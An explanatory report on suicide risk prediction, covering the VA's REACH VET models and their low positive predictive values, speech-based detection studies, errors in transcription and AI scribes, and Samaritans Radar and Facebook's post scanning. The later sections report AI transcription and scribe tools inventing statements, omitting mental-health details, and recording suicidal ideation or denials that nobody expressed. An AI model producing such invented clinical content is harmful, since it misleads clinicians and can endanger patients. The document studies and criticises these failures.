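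Researchers have tested such predictions on patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for more than forty years. The VA health system now has about six million patients. In the talk *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, McCarthy says that VA hospitals' own reports identify only about one in three suicides among them. VA researchers therefore use the National Death Index, a register of death certificates.

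### Pokorny's false positives

In an early test, *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983), Alex Pokorny rated 4,800 men admitted to the psychiatric service of the VA hospital in Houston on most of the measures that earlier researchers had linked to suicide, and judged 803 of them to be at high risk. According to *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017), 30 of the 803 died by suicide over the next five years, so 773 of the flags were false and the PPV was 3.7%. Another 37 men died by suicide among the 3,997 he had not flagged, more than half of the 67 suicides.

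Pokorny wrote that a test finding only half of future suicides would be very helpful if it produced no false positives. His own flags had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, and he concluded that identifying the particular people who would die was "not currently feasible".

Better data have since improved the ranking without removing the false positives. Nielssen and colleagues describe a study that used machine learning on detailed Army records to predict suicide among US soldiers leaving psychiatric hospitals. The 5% of cases that the model ranked highest included just over half of the suicides in the following year, a likelihood ratio of about 11, four times Pokorny's. But only 36 of the 2,689 cases in that group ended in suicide, a PPV of 1.3%. This PPV is lower than Pokorny's partly because the Army study counted deaths over one year and he counted them over five.

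### REACH VET flags one patient in a thousand

In 2017, VA began using a prediction model nationwide in a programme called REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment). Every month, the programme scores everyone who has used VA care in the past two years.

The original model was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted risk factors and converts the total into a probability. Its 61 inputs came from coded fields in the medical record, such as age, diagnoses, medication, past suicide attempts and emergency visits. It did not use the text of clinicians' notes, so a remark that a patient seemed hopeless could not affect the prediction unless somebody also entered a code for it.

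*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) describes how the programme flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk at each of 141 VA facilities. A coordinator passes each name to a clinician who treats the patient. The clinician reviews the patient's care, tries to make contact, and may offer a safety plan (written steps for getting through a crisis), closer monitoring or help with coping. This process includes the conversation with a gatekeeper that scanning software often leaves out. By September 2021, staff had tried to reach 99% of flagged patients, and 89% of those attempts succeeded.

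*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction model* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) recomputed the model's scores for five months of 2018 and counted outcomes within 30 days. In an average month, the model flagged 6,276 of 6,277,109 patients.

| Outcome within 30 days | All cases | Cases among flagged patients | PPV | Share of cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
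| Death by suicide | 179 | 3.4 | 0.054% | 98.1% |
| Suicide attempt or death by suicide | 2,236 | 325 | 5.2% | 85.5% |

The results in the first row are poor partly because of the system's design. Even if VA had flagged all 179 people who died, the PPV would have been only 2.8%, because VA flags many more people than die by suicide in a month. A system that flags one patient in a thousand will also miss most suicides unless its ranking is nearly perfect. Flagged patients were about 19 times as likely to die by suicide as the rest, which is a strong signal, but the monthly base rate is only one in 35,000.

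The results in the second row are much better, even though nobody trained the model to predict attempts. Some of the difference may be because clinicians see flagged patients more often, so they probably hear about and record more of their attempts.

Harris and colleagues note that the programme was already running in 2018 and may have prevented some of the outcomes they counted. They expect this effect to be small, given what evaluations of the programme have found.

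### Attempts fell, but deaths did not

It is hard to tell whether REACH VET helps, because patients tend to enter the top 0.1% of risk scores at a bad time and many would improve anyway. McCarthy and colleagues therefore made three comparisons. They measured how flagged patients changed from the six months before the flag to the six months after it, and subtracted the change among patients just below the cut-off, in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%. They then subtracted the same difference for 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, from that result.

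Under REACH VET, the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points in the flagged group and 4 points in the group below it, a difference of 6. In the earlier period, the falls were 7 and 3 points, a difference of 4. The programme was therefore associated with an extra fall of 2 points, or 5 points after adjustment for age and sex. Both figures favour the programme, but the estimate is not very precise, because it more than doubled after such a modest adjustment.

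Flagged patients also had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Among those who had not had a safety plan in the past two years, 16.8% got one within six months, compared with 12.8% of similar patients before the programme. Five in six still got no new plan, so being flagged often changed less than the programme's description suggests.

McCarthy and colleagues found no effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk of Suicide*, followed more patients for longer and also found none. They compared death rates using hazard ratios, where a ratio below 1 would favour the programme. The ratio for suicide was 1.18 at six months, 1.25 at a year and 0.92 at two years, none significantly different from 1. The two-year estimate is compatible with anything from 32% fewer suicides to 24% more. Nobody has shown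 that REACH VET prevents deaths, though it may well prevent some.

### The new model of 2025

These evaluations all concern the original model, which VA replaced with REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. The new version combines several models and uses 650 predictors, including some that describe the area where a patient lives. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide risk* reports that the developers used records from 2016 to 2019 for more than seven million veterans, and that the new version identifies cases better and concentrates risk more strongly in the flagged group.

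*Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the update also adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as risk factors and drops race and ethnicity. The update responds in part to critics who accused VA of neglecting women veterans, whose suicide rate rose by 24% between 2020 and 2021.

Adding inputs to a model does not always improve its predictions. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* describes a version of the model for veterans who had been in contact with the courts or prisons, a group with an especially high suicide rate. Adding family discord, severe pain, a positive suicide screen and past attempts that caused injury did not significantly change its accuracy.

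### What the notes add

VA has a separate tool that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts in the medical notes of patients at its specialist clinics for post-traumatic stress disorder, according to GovExec (2025). Researchers have also tried adding notes to the main risk models.

In *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*, Dimambro, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes contain predictive information that REACH VET lacks. They compared 2,842 patients who died by suicide in 2017 or 2018 with 14,042 living patients from the same facilities who had the same REACH VET percentile. REACH VET alone could do no better than chance at telling the two groups apart, so any AUC above 0.5 measures what the notes add. They used notes from the month before each death but left out the last five days, in case staff had written some of them after the patient died.

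They turned the notes into numbers in two ways. One method used dictionaries of words for emotions and themes, such as kinship or pleasure, and the other counted the words and word pairs that appeared. The counts generally worked better than the dictionaries. Notes improved predictions most among patients whom REACH VET had placed at low or moderate risk, where a doctor's remark is less likely to repeat what the codes already contain. In the highest-risk group, the models that produced a yes-or-no prediction for each patient flagged nobody and were still 81% accurate.

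Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models*, studied 414,043 discharges from VA psychiatric units. Their model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, but it takes a patient's history as a sequence of medical codes. It uses the notes only through a separate program, which searches them for 11 factors, such as social isolation, unstable housing and pain, and labels each one as current, past, absent or unknown. Adding these factors to everything else in the model raised the AUC only from 0.629 to 0.640.

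Yang and colleagues trained the model on earlier discharges and tested it on 126,800 later ones. The next table gives results for the 5% of discharges with the highest predicted risk.

| Time after discharge | Share of suicides caught | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 41.3% | 0.19% |
| 30 days | 36.7% | 0.39% |
| 90 days | 34.0% | 0.82% |
| 180 days | 45.3% | 1.63% |

The last PPV is consistent with the suicide rate in the test period, which implies that about 226 discharges were followed by a suicide within 180 days. The model flagged 45.3% of these, or about 102, out of 6,340 flagged discharges in total, which gives a PPV of 1.6%. The PPV is per discharge, not per person, so someone who was hospitalized three times counts three times.

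For comparison, Spittal and colleagues list an earlier VA model, from *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, as identifying 22.4% of suicides within a year at about the same specificity. The transformer would be a big improvement if its results hold up, but they contradict each other. Yang and colleagues report that the top 10% of discharges by predicted risk included 79% of the suicides and the top 20% included 91%. Those figures require an AUC of at least 0.83, but the paper reports 0.64. One set of figures must be wrong, so another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the 45.3%.

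A patient who is flagged but does not die by suicide can still have suicidal thoughts. When Yang and colleagues set the specificity at 90%, 0.3% of flags were followed by suicide within 30 days and 2.0% by an attempt, but 33.2% were correct for suicidal thoughts. Such thoughts are common among people who have just left a psychiatric ward, however, so a random selection of these patients would also include many who have them.

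### Checking calibration against deaths

Recorded deaths also make it possible to test whether a model's probabilities are right. Researchers sort patients into groups by predicted risk, then compare the average prediction in each group with the share who died. Yang and colleagues summarise the result as the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the two, with larger groups counting for more:

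expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of patients in the group × |average prediction − observed share who died|)

The transformer's average error was 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.025 for a combination of older methods. Only about 0.18% of discharges in the test period led to a suicide within 180 days, so the transformer's error is about eight times the average risk. Yang and colleagues take the result as a sign of reliability, but a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have a much lower error, about 0.002.

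The training method may explain much of the gap. Because suicide was so rare, the researchers gave each discharge followed by suicide about 26 times the weight of other discharges to keep the model from overlooking the outcome. This weighting tends to inflate the scores, as balanced training data do, so the scores need correcting before clinicians see them.

A well-calibrated model can become miscalibrated when the suicide rate changes. Between the training and test periods of this study, the suicide rate after discharge rose from 284.5 to 361.4 per 100,000 person-years. A model with perfect calibration in the first period would have predicted about a fifth too few deaths in the second, even if it ranked patients just as well. If only the overall rate has changed, multiplying each patient's predicted odds by the ratio of the new rate to the old one, here about 1.27, roughly restores calibration.

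*Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* reports a similar problem with a model in live use, which predicted suicide attempts in a large US health system. Its probabilities at first differed significantly from the observed rates, but the researchers found no significant difference after recalibrating it. The AUC was 0.84 across the whole system but 0.63 among psychiatric inpatients, who are harder to tell apart because nearly all of them have serious risk factors.

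REACH VET is less exposed to this kind of drift because it flags a fixed share of patients, whatever their predicted probabilities. Its ranking can still become less accurate, and VA kept the same weights from 2017 until the 2025 update. In the original development work, the top 0.1% of patients died by suicide at a rate of 1,079 per 100,000 a year. The 2018 data of Harris and colleagues imply a rate of about 650. Drift could explain the lower rate, but so could chance, successful treatment or a difference between the two versions of the model. With three or four deaths a month among flagged patients, chance alone could easily put a year's total 30% above or below the expected number.

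A model can be calibrated overall but wrong about particular groups. Dimambro and colleagues compared patients who died by suicide with living patients matched on REACH VET percentile. Black patients made up 5.4% of those who died and 11.7% of the living, while women made up 4.2% and 7.7%. This suggests that, at the same score, both groups were about half as likely to die by suicide as other patients. Removing race from the inputs does not correct such a gap and could widen it, because the model then has less information to tell the groups apart.

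### The same model in six populations

VA's results are typical of the field. In the review by Spittal and colleagues, the pooled likelihood ratio for suicide was 9.9, with a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%, so the models missed more than half of the people who died. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias. Studies that compared selected cases with selected controls also made the models look more accurate than they were. Their pooled sensitivity for self-harm was 82%, compared with 46% in studies that followed whole groups of patients.

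The table below gives the review's one-year PPVs for more populations and likelihood ratios. Existing models fall roughly between the 6 and 10 columns.

| Outcome and population | Base rate | PPV at a ratio of 6 | PPV at 10 | PPV at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Suicide after psychiatric discharge | 0.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 8.4% | 13.2% | 23.3% |
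| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Self-harm after psychiatric discharge | 6.5% | 29.4% | 41.0% | 58.2% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 53.3% | 65.6% | 79.2% |

Moving down a few rows raises the PPV more than doubling the likelihood ratio does. But the PPVs in the bottom rows are higher than a hospital can usually expect, because it wants to predict the next few days or weeks. When the period is shortened to four weeks, the base rate of self-harm after psychiatric discharge falls from 6.5% to 2.1%, and even a likelihood ratio of 20 gives a PPV of only 30%.

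### Does a low PPV matter?

Spittal and colleagues conclude that these models are not accurate enough to screen patients or decide who gets treatment. They want hospitals to assess the needs of everyone who comes in after self-harm, treat the causes of risk that can change, and offer everyone effective aftercare. England's clinical guidelines already recommend this kind of assessment.

Nielssen and colleagues argue that risk categories should not decide who gets care. A hospital can't justify imposing a burdensome or coercive intervention on a high-risk group in which nearly everybody would have survived without it. It also has no good reason to withhold a harmless, effective intervention from the low-risk group, whose members are still far more likely to die by suicide than the general public.

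Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, reply that critics are judging these models by the wrong measure. (Fazel helped develop one such tool, OxSATS, which estimates the risk of suicide in the year after self-harm.) Because a good model gives a probability and its users choose the threshold, Seyedsalehi and Fazel would judge it first on its ranking and calibration. They complain, fairly, that researchers in this field have almost entirely neglected calibration. Whether a PPV is too low depends on what the flag leads to, and a low PPV may be acceptable if the response is inexpensive and harmless.

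They cite a 2021 study by Ross and colleagues on how accurate a model would need to be to be cost-effective in US primary care. The next table gives the required PPVs at 95% specificity.

| Intervention | PPV needed for suicide attempts | PPV needed for suicide deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and phone calls | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.7% | 0.2% |

At a PPV of 0.07%, about 1,400 people would receive a safety plan and phone calls for each one who would otherwise die by suicide. Spittal and colleagues report from the same study that a sensitivity of 17% would be enough for a programme of contact and follow-up, and 36% for the therapy. These correspond to likelihood ratios of about 3.4 and 7, and the pooled estimate of 9.9 exceeds both. VA's transformer, with a PPV of 1.6% for deaths, would easily exceed the 0.07% threshold if its results are right. The original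 REACH VET model had a PPV of 0.054% for deaths over 30 days, which is below the threshold, but 0.28% of its flagged patients died by suicide within six months, which is above it. Whether that model is accurate enough therefore depends on how long a phone call is supposed to help.

Spittal and colleagues accept these calculations but object that a strict threshold gives the intervention to few people and misses most of those who will die. This objection is strongest in a hospital, where staff are already treating the patient and can assess everyone, and weaker for a system with six million patients, which cannot phone them all every month. If VA has enough staff to call 6,300 people, calling those at 19 times the usual risk is better than picking names at random, as long as the other patients keep their ordinary care.

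The argument for cheap interventions also assumes that they work on the people whom the model flags. Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no trial that had tested this for any suicide prediction model, and they recommend randomised trials. Such a trial could measure attempts fairly quickly, but Dent and colleagues estimate that it would need about 1.4 million patients like those in REACH VET to detect a 10% difference in the risk of dying by suicide over a year.

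## Recorded and dictated speech

People also leave voice memos, dictate journals and talk to doctors while software records them. Suppose the person who wrote the diary entry about the headphones had dictated it to a phone instead. "Calm today" might sound cheerful, or it might sound flat after a long pause. A listener would probably interpret the two quite differently, but the transcripts would be identical.

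Acoustic features are numbers calculated from the sound of a person's speech. The simplest are pitch, energy (roughly loudness), speaking rate and the length of pauses. Others measure breathiness or small irregularities in how the vocal cords vibrate. Since at least 1992, researchers have described the voices of suicidal patients as hollow, toneless and monotonous, but tiredness, a cold or depression without suicidal thoughts can also flatten a voice.

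### From a recording to a score

Software can analyse the sound of a recording, its words, or both. To analyse the sound, it cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, often 50 milliseconds long, measures hand-picked acoustic features in each, and summarises the results, for example as an average and a spread. To analyse the words, a speech recognition program produces a transcript, and other software counts types of words in it or passes it to a language model. A classifier then turns the results into a score. Many newer systems replace the hand-picked acoustic features with features that a neural network has learned from thousands of hours of speech.

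### Veterans talking about their health

Belouali, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans*, studied 588 recordings by 124 veterans with Gulf War illness. Over a year, an app repeatedly asked the veterans the researchers' open-ended questions about their recent health and what they expected from the study. The paper calls their recorded answers "audio diaries". The questions were not about suicide, so a detector would mostly have to rely on implicit signs.

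The veterans also filled in the PHQ-9 each time. The researchers labelled a recording suicidal if the veteran reported any thoughts of death or self-harm on the questionnaire's ninth item. They labelled 84 recordings (14%) this way.

Suicidal recordings were on average flatter, less animated and breathier, though each difference was small. They did not differ significantly in loudness, pauses or the use of positive and negative emotion words. The best voice-only model had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for words alone and 0.80 for both together.

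The combined model had a sensitivity of 84% (86% in the abstract), a specificity of 70% and a PPV of 32%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers started with 679 features, more than they had recordings, and kept the 15 that seemed most useful. The rule of thumb of ten cases per feature would require 6,790 suicidal recordings. The researchers also tried six algorithms and several minimum recording lengths before choosing the best combination.

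People who hid their suicidal thoughts count as non-suicidal, as in the Twitter study by Roy and colleagues, although a voice detector would be most useful for them. For everyone else, one question on a form already provides the answer that the model is meant to infer from about 44 seconds of speech.

### The SpeechWellness Challenge

At the speech-research conference Interspeech 2025, teams competed to detect suicide risk in the same set of recordings. *The 1st SpeechWellness Challenge* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the 600 participants, aged 10 to 18, from 47 schools in the Chinese city of Yunfu. Each read a fable aloud, described a picture of a facial expression, and answered a question about whether they had ever felt extreme distress and how they coped with it. Trained interviewers assessed their current suicide risk with a standard diagnostic interview. The sample was designed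 so that half of the participants were at risk.

The organisers tested the systems on 100 participants whose labels they had withheld. Their own simplest system, which used only acoustic features, was 51% accurate, about the same as tossing a coin, and a stronger one was 61% accurate. Teams submitted 186 systems, of which 14 beat the stronger one, and the best was 74% accurate. If all 186 had been guessing independently, the best would have scored about 64%, so the winning system's predictions reflected a real signal. It would probably be a little less accurate on new people, since it was the best of many attempts on a small test.

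*Leveraging Large Language Models for Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, which combined several voice models with models that read the transcripts. The team used DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, to check each answer to the distress question for self-harm, conflict with parents or friends, social support, unhealthy ways of coping, and exercise. Predictions based on these five yes-or-no judgements were 65% accurate in cross-validation, better than those from any other single component. The accuracy of a combination of voice models alone fell from 71% on the development data to 54% on the test data.

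The words therefore seem to have mattered more than the voice, the reverse of what Belouali and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the challenge asked participants directly about distress, whereas people record voice memos without being asked about it. Another is that the organisers had altered the voices to protect participants' privacy. *In-context learning capabilities of Large Language Models to detect suicide risk* (Roquefort, Ducorroy and Riad, 2025) used only the words because of this alteration. The organisers' stronger system did no worse on the altered voices (61%) than on the originals (60%), but its accuracy on the originals was already so low that it had little room to fall.

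Some of the signal may also have come from the participants' sex. Among the 500 whose labels the teams could see, girls made up 76% of those at risk and 63% of the others. A program that labelled every girl as at risk and every boy as not at risk would have been 56% accurate.

Gao and colleagues report an accuracy and an F1 of 74%, which on a balanced test implies that sensitivity and specificity were both about 74%. The next table shows the PPV of both studies recalculated for lower base rates. The realistic rates are the shares of US adults (5.3%) and US teenagers (10.3%) who have serious suicidal thoughts in a year. This measure only roughly matches what the studies labelled, and the rate in Yunfu may differ.

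| Study | Cases in the sample | PPV in the sample | PPV at the US rate | PPV at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 14% | 32% | 14% | 2.8% |
| SpeechWellness winner | 50% | 74% | 25% | 2.8% |

The two systems perform almost equally well, with likelihood ratios of about 2.8. The 74% looks much better mainly because half of the participants were cases. In a school of 1,000 teenagers with the US rate of serious suicidal thoughts, the winning system would flag about 309, of whom 233 would not have had such thoughts.

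Later work uses a larger version of the dataset. In *Towards Cross-Task Suicide Risk Detection via Speech LLM*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a single model on ten speaking tasks and 1,223 participants. *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection* (2025) reports that 53.4% of these participants were at risk, so the model's results would need the same correction.

### What transcription loses and invents

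Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a transcript by its word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words spoken

The word error rate of a speech transcript counts every word equally, so dropping an "um" counts as much as dropping the "not" in "I'm not going to hurt myself". *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy*, a 2020 test on therapy sessions, reported a word error rate of 25% overall and 34% in sentences that clinicians had identified as related to harm.

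Speech recognition has since improved. Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, to transcribe six simulated interviews in German and measured an error rate of 9.4%. That is still about 250 errors in an average interview, and they had removed filler words such as "uhm" before counting.

*Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) reports that Whisper had error rates of about 9 to 10% on older people's spontaneous speech, with many deletions, especially of hesitations. These deletions make a transcript easier to read, but they can also remove evidence of risk, because Wu and colleagues list frequent hesitations among the signs of suicidal speech.

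Whisper also sometimes outputs sentences that nobody spoke. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which about 1% of transcripts contained invented material, 38% of it potentially harmful or misleading. The problem was more common in recordings with long pauses. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that the defect can spread to other systems, because developers train some of them on Whisper's transcripts. *WhisperD* (2025) found that, for speakers with dementia, Whisper returned nothing when a voice was too quiet and invented text when it failed to recognize the speech.

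In the veterans' study, 15 recordings produced no text, and the researchers excluded them because they were empty or contained very little speech. These made up 6% of the suicidal recordings and 2% of the others. The numbers are small, but someone who opens an app and says almost nothing may be the kind of person a detector should notice.

### Speech recorded for another purpose

The veterans and the teenagers knew that researchers wanted their recordings and answered set questions, whereas someone who dictates a journal or leaves a voice memo chooses the subject and may whisper, ramble or stop halfway. Evidence on detecting suicide risk in such recordings is thin. Belouali and colleagues note that most earlier research used clinical interviews. The closest study they cite analyzed 43 people's natural phone conversations and detected recent suicidal thoughts with an AUC of only 0.63.

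There is more evidence on AI scribes, which record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the clinical note. A patient who came about a sore knee may mention in passing that there is little point in going on. If the scribe leaves the remark out, it won't reach the next doctor or a model that processes medical notes.

Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, gave seven commercial AI scribes recordings of eight acted consultations. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors and inventions 7.8%, but doctors rated 18.8% of the inventions as serious, compared with 5.3% of the omissions.

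The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose 20 AI scribes for its health services. Each vendor submitted notes on the same two simulated consultations. Seventeen of the 20 scribes missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one note, and six did so in both. Nine invented information, such as anxiety that nobody had mentioned. Note accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, with no minimum required.

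Many of the errors seem to occur when software condenses a transcript into a note. In the German interviews, the notes GPT-4 wrote from Whisper's transcripts were 78% accurate, compared with 94% for notes written by humans. This was a small test of an old model, and current models may well do better.

Direct evidence about statements of suicide risk is mostly anecdotal. The Ontario audit does not specify whether the missing details concerned suicide, and none of the eight consultations in the study by Draper and colleagues was about suicide. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* (2026) cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, in which a social worker described a tool that recorded suicidal ideation when the client had "at no point" spoken of it. The social worker caught the error before it reached the case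 file.

An invented denial could be more dangerous, because it looks like routine reassurance and a busy clinician could easily miss it. Draper and colleagues give the example of "no chest pain" when nobody had discussed chest pain, and one of the Ontario scribes wrote "no masses found" without any basis. Recording "no suicidal thoughts" when nobody asked would be the same kind of error.

Software can also change how serious a statement sounds. An LSE study of case notes, described in LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, found that AI summaries often described women's needs as less serious than similar needs in men. The study used written notes, so it is only indirect evidence about scribes. The Carlat Report's *Transforming Psychiatric Documentation* warns of the opposite error, where a scribe turns "I sometimes wonder if life is worth it" into active suicidal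 ideation.

Even a complete note doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. *Changes in psychiatric documentation and treatment in primary care* compared more than 20,000 annual check-ups with and without AI scribes. Notes written with scribes contained more psychiatric symptoms, but clinicians using them were less likely to diagnose or treat depression. According to Psychiatric News, the researchers suggest that automation may make clinicians less active, much as autopilot can erode a pilot's skills. Scribes may also record minor complaints that a doctor would reasonably have left out.

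CASCAIDr (2026), a British community interest company, reports that some social workers never record their clients and instead dictate notes into the tool afterwards. Acoustic features from such a recording would describe the social worker's voice, not the client's.

### Accents, ages and microphones

According to the review *Speech Emotion Recognition in Mental Health*, detectors may work less well for people whose speech differs from the training data, which in this field are mostly in English and Mandarin. Vocal signs of risk can also differ between men and women. In one study in the review, agitation was associated with higher suicide risk in men but not in women, and training a separate model for each sex gave the best results.

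The evidence on accents is weak. The Ontario auditors warn that scribes may misunderstand patients with different accents, and criticise the province for not requiring vendors to show bias test results. In the German interviews, Whisper's error rate for the one non-native speaker was 8%, slightly better than average, but one speaker is too few to generalise from.

Age may also matter. When the children in the SpeechWellness Challenge read the fable aloud, the organisers' speech recognition program got 21% of the characters wrong. Some of these errors may have been the children's reading mistakes, since the organisers compared the transcripts with the printed fable.

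Neither main study tested recordings from people's own phones. Belouali and colleagues gave every veteran the same model of tablet, and the SpeechWellness interviewers used standard recorders in soundproof rooms. A different microphone, a noisy street or a phone held further from the mouth changes the measured energy of a voice, and energy was among the most useful features in the veterans' study.

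### What a voice gives away

A researcher can delete names from a transcript, but a voice can also identify the speaker. Wu and colleagues tested whether altering recordings hides the speaker's identity, using a program that checks whether two recordings come from the same person. The program's threshold was set so that it wrongly matched different speakers at the same rate as it failed to match the same speaker. Its error rate was 9% on the original recordings and 30% on the altered ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the alteration made the participants harder to recognise but did not make them anonymous. Removing more of the voice would protect them better, but could also remove the pitch and rhythm that a detector needs.

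A recorder also captures people who never agreed to its use. The Ontario auditors describe a hospital where an unapproved transcription tool recorded staff discussing patients at a meeting in 2024, then automatically sent the notes to current and former employees.

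## Facebook and Samaritans Radar: scanning posts for suicide risk

Scanning social media raises the same problem of consent on a much larger scale. In 2014 Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, released Samaritans Radar, an app that looked for worrying tweets and emailed people who followed the author. Three years later, Facebook began using software to find posts by people who might be suicidal and show them to its own staff, who sometimes called the emergency services. Neither organisation asked the authors first. Radar lasted nine days, while Facebook's parent company, Meta, still scans posts. One reason for the difference is that Facebook sent its flags to staff rather than to the author's followers.

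### Radar's emails to followers

Anyone on Twitter could sign up for Radar on a website. The app then checked tweets from every account they followed against a list of phrases. York University's *Failed Mental Health App Highlights Pitfalls of Social Media* (2015) gives the examples "I'm tired of being alone" and "Feeling sad", and the list also included "help me" and "hate myself". When a tweet matched, Radar emailed the subscriber a link to it, with advice on offering support. Samaritans stressed at the launch that only the subscriber received these emails and that Radar posted nothing on Twitter.

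A list of phrases can't take context into account. "Help me" matches a plea, but also a request for restaurant tips. The diary entry about the headphones contains none of the phrases above, so Radar might well have missed it. In *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014), the data protection blogger at Information Rights and Wrongs saw evidence of "a very large number of false positives", as one would expect from a crude keyword search. Even a fairly good list would have produced many. If it wrongly matched only 1% of tweets, a subscriber following 300 people who each tweeted once a day would get about three false alerts a day and would probably soon stop opening them.

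About 3,000 people had signed up for Samaritans Radar by 4 November 2014. According to the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, the app was monitoring over 900,000 accounts by 30 October, or roughly 300 for each subscriber. Samaritans did not notify the owners of these accounts. Responsible Data's *Reflection Stories 2, Communication* quotes Samaritans' director of communications, who argued that subscribers "would have sight of the information anyway" and that Radar only gave them a second chance to notice a friend's call for help.

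That may be true of each tweet, but agreeing to publish a tweet is different from agreeing to let software search it for signs of distress and send the result to somebody. Many followers would never see a tweet posted at three in the morning, but if Radar flagged it, any follower who had signed up was sent the tweet with a suggestion that the person who wrote it was vulnerable. A former Samaritans volunteer, quoted by Responsible Data (2016), pointed out that one of those followers might be a stalker, and doubted that people would keep tweeting about their mental health if they knew about the alerts. If they stopped, they would lose whatever support they had found on Twitter, and Radar would no longer have those tweets to scan.

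Samaritans responded by letting people opt out by direct message, which helped only those who had heard of Radar. The charity had legal advice that the app complied with the UK's Data Protection Act, according to Civil Society's *Samaritans pulls controversial Twitter Radar app*. One possible defence was that the Act allowed some processing of sensitive data without consent when necessary to protect someone's vital interests. Information Rights and Wrongs objected that this condition covers matters of life and death, such as giving an accident victim's medical history to a hospital. A low base rate would weaken the defence further, because it is hard to argue that scanning 900,000 accounts is necessary to save lives if hardly any of the people flagged are in danger.

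Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November and apologised a week later. In its own account, it mentions concerns about consent, self-censorship and bullies. It closed the app permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data. Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reports that the UK's data protection regulator concluded that Radar had not complied with the Data Protection Act.

### How Facebook trained its classifier

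Facebook at first relied on users to report worrying posts. It then used software to rank those reports by urgency, and later to look for posts that nobody had reported (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018, *Ethics and artificial intelligence*).

Ranking friends' reports by urgency is easier than scanning all posts. A friend has already found each reported post worrying, so the base rate is much higher. Staff also review the reports whatever their score, so a bad score causes a delay rather than a false flag. In *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, Facebook vice president Guy Rosen (2017) wrote that reports the software marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as others.

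To search all posts, Facebook's engineers first tried keywords, which worked poorly because people use the same words in jokes. They then trained a classifier on posts that users had reported and reviewers' decisions about those posts (Facebook, 2018). The first version split each post into short runs of words. It gave a positive weight to runs that appeared much more often in suicidal posts and a negative weight to runs that appeared much more often in other posts, then used these weights to score new posts.

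The choice of non-suicidal training examples mattered a great deal. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) reports that the model at first caught too many harmless posts to be a useful filter for reviewers. Facebook had an enormous supply of non-suicidal posts, but most ordinary posts don't mention killing or dying, so a model trained on them can do well by treating such words as proof of suicide risk. The team got better results with a much smaller set of posts that users had reported and reviewers had judged harmless. Many were like "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". Because "kill" now appeared in both the suicidal and non-suicidal examples, the model had to learn from the rest of the sentence. The Reddit study by Shimgekar and colleagues lacked difficult non-suicidal examples like these.

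Friends' comments provided context that the post lacked. "Are you OK?" was a strong sign that friends took a post seriously. "Tell me where you are" tended to appear under posts by people in imminent danger, and "Call anytime" under less urgent ones. A second classifier scored the comments. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then merged the post and comment scores with other information, such as the time of day and day of the week. Facebook later added neural networks, including one trained on individual comments from posts that staff had escalated for a possible in-person intervention.

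Comments are probably the system's best evidence of implicit risk. If the headphones entry appeared on Facebook, no word in it would stand out, but a friend who knew of no trip on Sunday might well write "Are you OK?" The software would then be passing on the friend's judgement. It would help least when nobody comments, and isolated people may be especially likely to need help.

The training data have a similar gap, because they contain only posts that somebody reported. The labels are proxies, because they record only reviewers' opinions. The researcher Megan Moreno told Scientific American that people sometimes block friends who report their posts, which makes those friends less likely to report again. Facebook would then lose training examples as well as reports.

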